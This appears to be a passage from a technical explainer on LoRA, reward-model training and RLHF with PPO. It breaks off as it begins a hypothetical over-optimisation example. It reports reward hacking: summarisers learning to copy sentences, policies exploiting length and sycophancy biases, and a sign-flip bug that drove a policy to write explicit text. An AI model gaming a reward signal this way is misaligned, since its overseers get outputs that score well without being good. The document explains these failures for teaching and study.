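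Using full fine-tuning's learning rate for LoRA can make LoRA look much worse than it is. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00005 scored 20.4% on a test of combining learned skills. Rank-32 LoRA scored 4.8% at the same rate, but 17.4% and 17.8% in two runs at four times that rate.

A learning rate can also be too high. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared full fine-tuning and LoRA at sorting prompts into safe and unsafe. At learning rates chosen in advance, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 percentage points. Cutting both rates to a quarter raised LoRA's validation accuracy by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2, so the original gap came mostly from the chosen rates. The best rates for the two methods again differed by a factor of ten.

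### Why reinforcement learning can use rank 1

Thinking Machines also tried reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct answer, and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1.

Its explanation is that a score carries very little information. An example answer specifies the token at every position, while a single right-or-wrong mark on a whole answer carries at most one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. The argument applies to standard reinforcement learning, which updates the model using one score per answer, and other algorithms might extract more information from each attempt. It also shows only that a small adapter has enough capacity, not that training will find good values for its weights, so the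 experiments are stronger evidence.

Other experiments have had similar results. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the study, shows that a rank-1 adapter on a 3-billion-weight model matched full fine-tuning's reward over 500 steps while using much less memory. The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes an RLHF experiment on a 7-billion-weight Llama model in which LoRA matched or slightly outperformed full fine-tuning.

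### Different weights behind equal scores

Two models can do a task equally well and still have quite different weights. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024; NeurIPS 2025) compared weight matrices before and after training. It used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-1 pieces, each with its own direction and strength. The strongest pieces have the most influence on what the matrix does.

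Full fine-tuning left the directions of the strongest pieces almost unchanged, but LoRA often added strong new pieces that were nearly at right angles to all the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. They appeared in RoBERTa, an older model that classifies text, and in 7-billion-weight Llama models trained on mathematics, code or instructions. In the mathematics models, they were present at rank 256 but not at rank 2,048. They could not be detected from task scores. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, RoBERTa scored 87.5% after full fine-tuning and 87.0% with rank-8 LoRA.

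The intruders did make the models forget more. Across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, models with more intruders had a higher loss on text like their pretraining data. To test whether the intruders were the cause, Shuttleworth and colleagues weakened the strongest one in each matrix. In a RoBERTa model trained to spot duplicate questions, reducing these intruders to 70% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Weakening original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse. In a rank-16 mathematics model, however, reducing the intruders to 30% removed almost half of the forgetting but lowered test accuracy by 15%.

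After training on a single task, LoRA models usually forgot less than fully fine-tuned ones, even when their task scores were equal. They forgot more at high learning rates. They also forgot more when the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row and merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next, because each task added its own intruders. A company with several house formats therefore has a reason to keep a separate adapter for each.

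The findings are compatible with Thinking Machines' results, which concern how well a model learns the task it trains on. Shuttleworth and colleagues show that equal performance on that task doesn't guarantee equal behaviour elsewhere. Unusual weights alone aren't evidence of bad behaviour, so the company would still have to test for it.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain that full fine-tuning avoids intruders because it spreads its changes over many directions, while LoRA concentrates them in a few. An intruder appears once the strongest of these changes passes a threshold that depends on the original matrix. In their rank-256 adapters, the share of matrices with intruders varied widely by model, from none in OLMo 2 to 91% in Mistral. Limiting the strength of the update in each matrix reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting task performance.

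### LoFT and other variants

Many researchers have tried to bring LoRA closer to full fine-tuning. LoFT, which Tastan and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, changes how the adapter learns. When ordinary LoRA changes $A$ and $B$ in the same step, their product changes by

$$B\,\Delta A + \Delta B\,A + \Delta B\,\Delta A$$

and the last term has no counterpart in full fine-tuning. LoFT removes it by updating $A$ and $B$ in turn. It also rescales the gradients, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the product the same but would change the next step. Finally, it adjusts Adam's running averages, which would otherwise describe earlier versions of $A$ and $B$.

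At rank 16, a Llama 7B model averaged 76.1% on eight tests of common-sense reasoning with LoFT, compared with 73.6% with LoRA. On Llama 3 8B the gain was smaller, from 85.0% to 85.6%. LoFT used about 26% more memory than LoRA at this rank. However, Tastan and colleagues took their learning rates from an earlier paper instead of tuning them for each method.

Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, tested whether such gains remain when the learning rate is tuned. They found that fewer than 30% of 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned it. They then compared plain LoRA with nine variants, including LoFT, over a wide range of learning rates. On mathematics with a 0.6-billion-weight model at rank 128, the ten methods' best scores were within 0.84 percentage points of one another. This weakens the case for LoFT but doesn't settle it, since LoFT's largest reported gains were at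 ranks of 4 and below, and the study's comparison across ranks covered only four variants, not including LoFT.

### Later tests on practical tasks

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) ran the test closest to the company's situation in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine models, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on 5,000 examples from each of four real customer tasks, including customer support and property leasing. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Increasing LoRA's rank helped up to about 64. When another model judged the outputs of the 8-billion-weight models, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning or better.

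Two of their results differ from those of the earlier studies. The best learning rate for LoRA was 0.001, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, so trying several rates is safer than relying on a fixed multiple. LoRA also didn't protect general abilities, since both methods made the models worse at following other instructions over repeated epochs, by similar amounts.

Dennis and colleagues found a much larger gap on multi-step procedures. They trained models on conversations that followed flowcharts, in which the right next step depended on what the customer had said. A judge model then scored 200 new conversations per condition from 1 to 5 for completing the procedure correctly:

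| Procedure | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 steps) | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Video-call support (14 steps) | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance claims (55 steps) | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On travel booking, the rank-32 model had a lower loss on unseen conversations than the fully fine-tuned model (0.81 against 0.89), even though it was much worse at following the procedure. This is a problem for Thinking Machines' supervised comparisons, which relied on loss alone.

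Dennis and colleagues argue that procedures need a high-rank update. When they split the changes made by full fine-tuning into components, the 128 largest accounted for only 43 to 51% of the total, measured by the sum of squares. But this describes the update that full fine-tuning found, and Shuttleworth and colleagues had already shown that a very different update can do a task equally well.

Dennis and colleagues also tried only one learning rate for LoRA, and held $\gamma$ at 2 for every rank. Thinking Machines divided $\gamma$ by the rank so that one learning rate would suit every rank. At rank 128, Dennis and colleagues' $\gamma$ was eight times as large as Thinking Machines', which could explain why the travel scores fell as the rank rose. That difference can't explain the score of 2.50 at rank 16, where the two values are the same. Tuning the learning rates would show how much of the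 gap is real.

O'Neill and colleagues' tasks are more like writing a two-line summary than holding a branching conversation, so an adapter is a sensible first choice for the company. If it later wants the model to guide customers through a refund, it should also try full fine-tuning and compare the two methods on whole conversations.

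## Collecting human judgements and training a reward model

Labellers can compare outputs even when they would struggle to write a good demonstration. Lambert considers judging answers far easier than writing them, for both people and AI models. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score outputs, and the scores predict which output labellers would choose.

### Why comparisons and not marks out of ten

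Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe problems with having labellers rate each output from 1 to 10. Two good labellers often ranked outputs similarly but used the scale differently. Many scores bunched at 7 and 8, so a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. The scores also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the changing outputs. The researchers switched to asking labellers which of four outputs was best.

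Some projects also record how strong a preference is. Labellers working on an early Anthropic model used an eight-point scale, from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with no option for a tie. Lambert says that most teams then train only on which answer was preferred. Meta also used the strength of the preference for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

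### From instructions to ranked outputs

The work starts with written instructions. Ziegler and colleagues gave labellers only a few lines on Reddit summaries. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used more detailed criteria, which told labellers to penalise needless small details as well as important omissions. The company would have to state in its instructions which faults matter most. If leaving out the request is worse than breaking the word limit, B ranks above A, and the full ranking is C, B, A.

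Next, the company needs suitable labellers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They checked how often candidates agreed with the researchers when flagging sensitive text and ranking outputs, with a loose cutoff of 75% for each. They also graded the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups each candidate felt able to judge.

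The outputs that people compare can come from several sources. Stiennon and colleagues used summaries from the current model, the model they had started from, the Reddit users who wrote the original posts, and various baselines. Lambert advises collecting comparisons on outputs from the model in training or a closely related one. Different models produce different kinds of outputs, and the reward model has to be reliable on the ones it will score.

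InstructGPT's labellers saw four to nine outputs for each prompt. They rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it made up information, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking several outputs together saves time because the labeller reads the prompt only once. Labellers could mark ties, but the researchers left these out of the training data.

Ziegler and colleagues relied on Scale AI, a data-labelling company, for quality control. Scale mixed in questions on which several trusted labellers had already agreed, and removed freelancers who did badly on them. But the language model was training while people were labelling, so some poor judgements went into the reward model before Scale caught the person responsible. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by collecting judgements in large batches and retraining between batches. OpenAI says the project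 paid about 80 contractors by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged, and gave them a chat room and video calls for questions.

Collecting human judgements is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with data delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, as a small one. He expects buyers to throw away more of the data from the early batches than from the later ones.

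Software can produce some comparisons without labellers. Lambert gives the example of asking a model for the same text with and without a constraint, then using the output written with the constraint as the preferred answer to the constrained prompt. The company could do this with its 25-word limit, after checking that the summary written with the limit obeys it. It would still need people to judge whether a summary covers what matters.

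### The pairwise loss

A reward model usually begins as a language model. Developers replace the final layer, which gives a raw score to every token in the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number, $r$, for a whole prompt and answer. They then train the model on the comparisons.

Training needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Let $p$ be the probability that a labeller prefers C to B. The odds are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model after a 1952 paper, is that the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of the odds:

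$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = r_C - r_B$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_C-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_C-r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Here, that is the labeller's choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

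Suppose the reward model currently gives summary A a score of 0, B a score of 1 and C a score of 2.

| Labeller's choice | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B over A | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| C over A | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| B over C | −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |

The last row shows a choice that the scores predict badly, and it has the largest effect on the weights. The derivative of the loss with respect to the preferred output's score is $-(1-p)$. When a labeller picks C over B, training pushes C's score up and B's down with a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.73 in the opposite direction when a labeller picks B over C.

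If 73% of labellers choose C and 27% choose B, these pushes cancel out and the difference stays at 1. The difference therefore reflects how often labellers choose C, not necessarily how much better they think it is.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 10, 11 and 12 would give exactly the same losses. Every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, so the loss doesn't depend on how Dana's summaries score relative to those of another email. A high score means only that labellers would probably choose a summary over lower-scoring ones, not that it is good in any absolute sense. Developers set the zero point themselves, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

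The Bradley–Terry assumption also restricts which preferences the model can represent. If the odds are 2.72 to 1 for C over B and the same for B over A, they must be 2.72 × 2.72, or about 7.4 to 1, for C over A. Real choices don't have to follow this pattern. People might even prefer C to B, B to A and A to C, which no set of scores can reproduce.

### Several comparisons from one ranking

A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, because each output pairs with $K-1$ others and $K(K-1)$ counts every pair twice. Four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The ranking C, B, A gives the three pairs in the first three rows of the table, and their mean loss is 0.25.

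These pairs aren't independent. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within one epoch, because each output could appear in up to eight gradient steps. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same step and averaging their losses. This also took less computation, because the model had to score each output only once.

Ziegler and colleagues asked only for the best of four, and trained the reward model to give that output the highest probability:

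$$P(\text{C is best}) = \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

With only our three summaries to choose from, this comes to 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. Choosing one summary takes less effort than ranking them all, but it doesn't show whether B is better than A.

Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 human choices to train models to write in a cheerful or descriptive style, and 60,000 to train them to summarize. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. In their tests, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. Newer open reward models vary widely in how much data they use. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists one trained on 80,000 pairs and another trained on more than 2.4 million, some of them labelled by AI.

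### How often people agree

Even people who know the task well often disagree about which output is better. Published agreement rates are hard to compare, because guessing gives 25% agreement when choosing the best of four outputs and 50% when choosing between two. The last column of this table roughly corrects for this by showing where each rate falls between chance and perfect agreement.

| Project | Who agreed | Choice | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
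|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with each other | Best of four | about 60% | 47% |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Authors with labellers | Best of four | 38–46% | 17–28% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | Better of two | 73% | 46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with labellers | Better of two | 77% | 54% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Training labellers with each other | Better of two | 72.6% | 45% |
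| Ouyang and colleagues | Held-out labellers with each other | Better of two | 77.3% | 55% |

After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally well in the first two projects, even though the raw figures are 60% and 73%. Agreement between researchers and labellers did improve in the second project, which fits with its closer supervision.

Ziegler and colleagues report the figures for the second row inconsistently. Their main text gives the agreement between authors and labellers as 38% for cheerful writing and 46% for Reddit summaries. A table in their appendix gives those two numbers as agreement among labellers, and lists agreement between authors and labellers as 44% and 38%. Both versions fall within the range shown.

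Agreement also depends on how similar the outputs are. Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which came from a single trained model, and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the disagreements may therefore have come from oversights or unclear criteria, although the researchers may also have persuaded one another.

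Disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict a single labeller's choices. If two labellers agree 73% of the time, the highest possible accuracy is between 73% and 84%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. The limit is 73% if all labellers agree on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest. It is 84% if every pair splits them 84 to 16, because a model could then always side with the majority. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on labellers whose choices they had trained on, so they predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller would.

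### What a reward model can learn instead of quality

A reward model can learn any feature that helps to predict labellers' choices, whether or not it makes an output better. Length is the best-known example. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries. Their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. But when the edits made the summary shorter, the model's rate was only 62.6%, compared with 76.4% for people. This would be a serious fault for the company, since C's only advantage over B is that it is shorter.

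The bias towards length starts in the data. OpenAI says the labellers in this project tended to prefer longer summaries. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research showing that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in many datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew towards them.

Tone can mislead a reward model too. *BiasReducer* (2026) describes a confidence bias, which favours assertive wording even when confidence is unrelated to correctness, and sycophancy, which favours answers that agree with the user. If a customer's email doesn't make clear whether they want a refund or a repair, "Request: Refund" might score higher than an honest "Request: Refund or repair (unclear)". A reward model can also favour hedging. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told labellers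 to reward humility about what the model knows.

Labellers' shortcuts can also affect the scores. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Checking whether a summary copies the source is a quick way to judge its accuracy, and some labellers apparently relied mostly on this check. This helped produce a summariser that mostly copied. Measuring agreement between labellers wouldn't have revealed the problem if they all used the same shortcut.

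Comparing outputs from well-known models can introduce a further bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models can favour the writing style of particular model families, and warns that RLHF may then train models to produce familiar phrasing instead of good answers.

Correcting one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when developers correct for length, training is most likely to favour sycophancy and confident wording instead. A uniform length penalty can also favour summaries that omit useful information, such as Dana's question about returning the kettle. The company would do better to check the 25-word limit with a program and ask labellers to compare only summaries that meet it.

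### How researchers test reward models

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't trained on, meaning how often it gives the preferred output the higher score. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark, appeared in 2024 with 2,985 prompts covering chat, safety and reasoning. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. Some training data also overlapped with RewardBench, and the makers of Skywork, a popular dataset, later removed 4,957 pairs for this reason.

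*RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder successor to RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes its 1,865 cases, which cover factual accuracy, mathematics, exact instructions, safety, staying on topic and ties. Except for the ties, each case has one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing would score 25%. Other benchmarks target particular weaknesses. The hard part of RM-Bench contains pairs of answers in which style and quality conflict. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs that test factual and logical correctness.

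A reward model's scores vary greatly from one test to another. In *WildReward* (2026), a 20-billion-weight reward model called InternLM2 scored 90.2% on the original RewardBench, 64.3% on JudgeBench, 62.8% on the hard part of RM-Bench and 61.0% on a set of human preferences. Someone who saw only the RewardBench score would greatly overestimate how well the model handles polished but worse answers.

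Some benchmarks also cover specific fields, such as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) for law. It includes language models that act as judges, comparing two answers in a prompt. The order of the answers can affect the judgement, so *LegalRewardBench* runs each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and averages the results.

*RewardBench 2* found that its benchmark scores were a strong guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished answers. For RLHF, a good score was necessary but not sufficient, because the result also depended on the training set-up. The paper advises teams to train their own reward model using the recipe of a top-ranked one, instead of downloading that model. The company should also keep some of its own comparisons for testing, including pairs in which the shorter summary is better.

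### Whose preferences count

Even an accurate reward model reflects the choices of particular people. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this for InstructGPT. Their labellers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and about three-quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35. The researchers also had a large influence, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases. They told labellers to prioritize helpfulness when judging training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, whose interests may differ from those of the people using their products.

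Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of individual labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, then repeatedly trained on four groups and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the labellers had similar preferences. But they had all passed the same screening, so the test doesn't measure how well the scores would suit other people.

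The pairwise loss fits a single score to each summary, even when people disagree for good reasons. Suppose the company's refunds team always prefers C, while its complaints team always prefers B because it needs the full history. If the refunds team supplies 73% of the labels, the best fit puts C one point above B. The reward model would learn the same gap if everyone preferred C but picked the wrong summary 27% of the time. It cannot distinguish the complaints team's needs from random mistakes, and a language model trained on its scores would learn to write C for both teams. If the complaints team had supplied most of the labels, B would have scored higher.

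Collecting several labels for each comparison would at least reveal such splits, but Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money. They point out that the average preference may be the wrong target. For text that mainly affects a minority group, for example, developers may want to give that group's judgements more weight. Ouyang and colleagues also suggest training models that can adapt to different groups' preferences. The company could try this by naming the team in each prompt and collecting comparisons from both teams.

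Current reward models aren't good at adapting in this way. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticises standard benchmarks for measuring general quality and overlooking how preferences differ between users. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether 24 reward models could rank answers to suit different users' preferences, and the best model picked the right answer only 49.27% of the time. Until reward models improve, it matters a great deal who does the labelling. OpenAI argues that when people might disagree about how a model should behave, those affected should help to define good behaviour, and researchers' labels shouldn't serve as the standard. In the summary example, this means asking the company staff who will read the summaries to judge them.

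## Reinforcement learning against the reward model

The reward model can only score summaries, so the next stage of RLHF uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write summaries that score well. Researchers call this language model the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. They also keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, to measure how much the policy has changed.

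### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The policy writes a summary of an email, sampling one token at a time.
2. The reward model gives the finished summary a score, $r$.
3. The software subtracts a penalty if the policy is now more likely than the reference model to write that summary.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights. Summaries that did better than expected become more likely, and those that did worse become less likely.

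The updated policy then summarises new emails, and the loop repeats. Ziegler and colleagues used 2 million sampled outputs in each main run.

Step 3 turns the score into the reward that the policy trains on:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log u, \qquad u = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the email, $y$ is the summary, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose A, B and C are the only summaries of Dana's email that the reference model can write, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the reward model gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2. The policy starts identical to the reference model, so the ratio $u$ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. Later the policy writes C with probability 0.3. The logarithm of 0.3/0.1 is 1.10, so with $\beta$ at 0.5, C's reward falls from 2 to 1.45.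 If A's probability has meanwhile dropped to 0.3, the logarithm of 0.3/0.6 is −0.69, and A's reward rises from 0 to 0.35. These changes in reward pull the policy back towards the reference model, and they grow as the policy moves further away.

PPO compares each reward with the reward predicted by another network, the value network. The difference, called the advantage, shows whether the reward is better or worse than expected. At the start of training, the average score for Dana's email is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5, so summary C has an advantage of 1.5 and summary A has an advantage of −0.5. In practice, PPO estimates an advantage for each token, although the reward model scores only the whole summary.

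PPO also limits how much one batch of summaries can change the policy. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho \hat{A},\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where $\hat{A}$ is the advantage and $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. The clip function keeps $\rho$ within the given range. With $\epsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, a successful summary can push "Refund" from 0.20 up to 0.24, and beyond that the batch gives no reason to raise it further. The limit matters because PPO reuses each batch, four times in Ziegler and colleagues' runs. It restrains movement away from the most recent version of the policy, whereas the penalty in step 3 restrains movement away from the reference model.

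All this takes a lot of compute because the software has to run the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value network its own weights because sharing weights with the policy partly destroyed the policy's pretrained abilities early in training. Their larger policy, with 6.7 billion weights, took about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning.

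The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against thinking of RLHF as supervised fine-tuning with a different loss. The current policy generates the training answers, so they are on-policy data. This lets training correct mistakes the policy actually makes, but the answers can also drift away from the kind the reward model was trained to score.

### What the penalty does

The average of the logarithm in the penalty, taken over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

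$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when each answer has the same probability under both models, and positive otherwise. A policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has a divergence of 0.24 from the reference model. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

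Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6 nats when training a model to write descriptively and 10 when training it to write cheerfully. At 10 nats, a text written by the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. To hit these targets, the software raised $\beta$ slightly when the divergence was too high and lowered $\beta$ when the divergence was too low.

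Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling on a single way of answering, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. In Ziegler and colleagues' style experiments, the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only how cheerful or descriptive it was. When the researchers removed the penalty from a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

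A software bug once showed how well the penalty preserves fluent language. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but a second reversal kept the penalty working. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers discovered the problem only after training had finished, because they were asleep while it ran.

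### The best possible policy

For any reward model and any $\beta$, a formula gives the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute the result into the average reward. The average becomes

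$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For Dana's email with $\beta$ at 1, the formula multiplies the three reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74, and dividing each by their total, 2.15, gives the second row of this table.

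| | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| $\beta$ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| $\beta$ = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| $\beta$ = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

At $\beta$ = 1, the policy still writes B more often than C, although C scores higher. The reference model wrote B three times as often as C, and C's one-point lead multiplies its odds against B by only 2.72. If the reference model had written B and C equally often, the policy would choose C over B 73% of the time, the same as the share of labellers that the reward model predicts would prefer C. A smaller $\beta$ moves the policy further towards always writing the response that most labellers prefer.

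An answer to which the reference model gives zero probability stays at zero, however high its score. In practice, the policy has to produce a good summary by chance before training can reinforce it, so the company has reason to fine-tune on example summaries first. The house format is then already fairly common when reinforcement learning begins.

Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, because the sum covers every possible answer. PPO approaches the best policy by trial and error. Ziegler and colleagues measured how close PPO came by using a small GPT-2 with a known reward and estimating the best policy from a large number of samples. After 2 million outputs a significant gap remained, but more training closed most of it.

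### How a summariser learned to copy

Ziegler and colleagues' main experiments used the version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. For the style tasks, they trained the model using 5,000 human choices. Labellers preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerful writing and 86% for descriptive writing. Using 20,000 choices did no better. For cheerfulness, labellers also preferred the trained model's text 77% of the time to text from a model whose reward came from an automatic classifier of product reviews, so the human judgements captured something the classifier missed.

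With 60,000 choices, the summarisers mostly learned to copy whole sentences. According to figures from OpenAI, the share of copied sentences rose from about 4% to 71% on Reddit posts and from 8% to 98% on news articles. These summarisers seemed to do even better with labellers, who preferred their Reddit summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time and their news summaries 84% of the time. Labellers slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the text.

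The copying arose because some labellers apparently treated copied text as a sign of accuracy. The original GPT-2 occasionally copied a sentence, and those sentences were usually true. Labellers picked the summaries that contained them, and the reward model learned to score such summaries highly. PPO then made them more common, which was what it was meant to do, but the reward measured the wrong thing. Copying did have a benefit, as the researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate after training, compared with 6 of 30 before. However, they thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better.

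Ziegler and colleagues also compared two ways of collecting labels. In one, people judged only outputs from the original GPT-2. In the other, they kept judging new outputs as the policy changed, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. The two methods did about equally well for style. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with the second method 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which gives 65% for news.

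Fresh labels help because the policy's outputs change. A reward model trained only on GPT-2's mostly inaccurate summaries has little basis for scoring the very different ones that appear later. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style was easier because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from a few examples. It is uncertain how much fresh labels help with summaries, because results varied considerably between training runs.

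### Better labels, better summaries

In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues supervised the labellers more closely and kept checking that their choices matched the researchers' idea of a good summary. They also used larger models and started reinforcement learning from a model already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

Labellers preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion weights to the Reddit users' own summaries in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. A policy with 6.7 billion weights reached about 70%. On a scale from 1 to 7, labellers gave the top overall score to 45% of the larger policy's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries. The biggest gains were in coverage.

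Part of the improvement came from length. Labellers preferred longer summaries, and the policies adapted by learning, according to OpenAI, to write the longest ones allowed. Correcting for length lowered the larger policy's figure from 70% to 65%, and length accounted for about a third of that policy's lead over supervised training. To keep its own policy from drifting towards summary B, the company could give any summary over 25 words a fixed low reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did for outputs that lacked a suitable ending.

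The policies also worked on news articles, though their human feedback had covered only Reddit posts. The 6.7-billion-weight policy did almost as well as a model of the same size fine-tuned on news summaries, with summaries about half as long. This suggests that training had improved summarising in general.

Reddit users wrote the human summaries quickly at the end of their own posts, so beating them is less impressive than beating the best summaries people can write. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to spend the same amount on high-quality demonstrations and train a model on those for comparison. Their results show that human feedback worked better than imitating the available summaries, but not that it is the best way to spend a labelling budget.

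### When the score rises and quality falls

Training can also optimise a policy too far against a reward model. The policy then learns to produce outputs that score well without being good, and its score keeps rising while the quality of its outputs falls. This is called over-optimisation, and it is a form of reward hacking.

The example needs only one more summary to show how this happens. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. Suppose the company's reward model has the same fault, and the reference model has a 0.001 probability of writing summary D:

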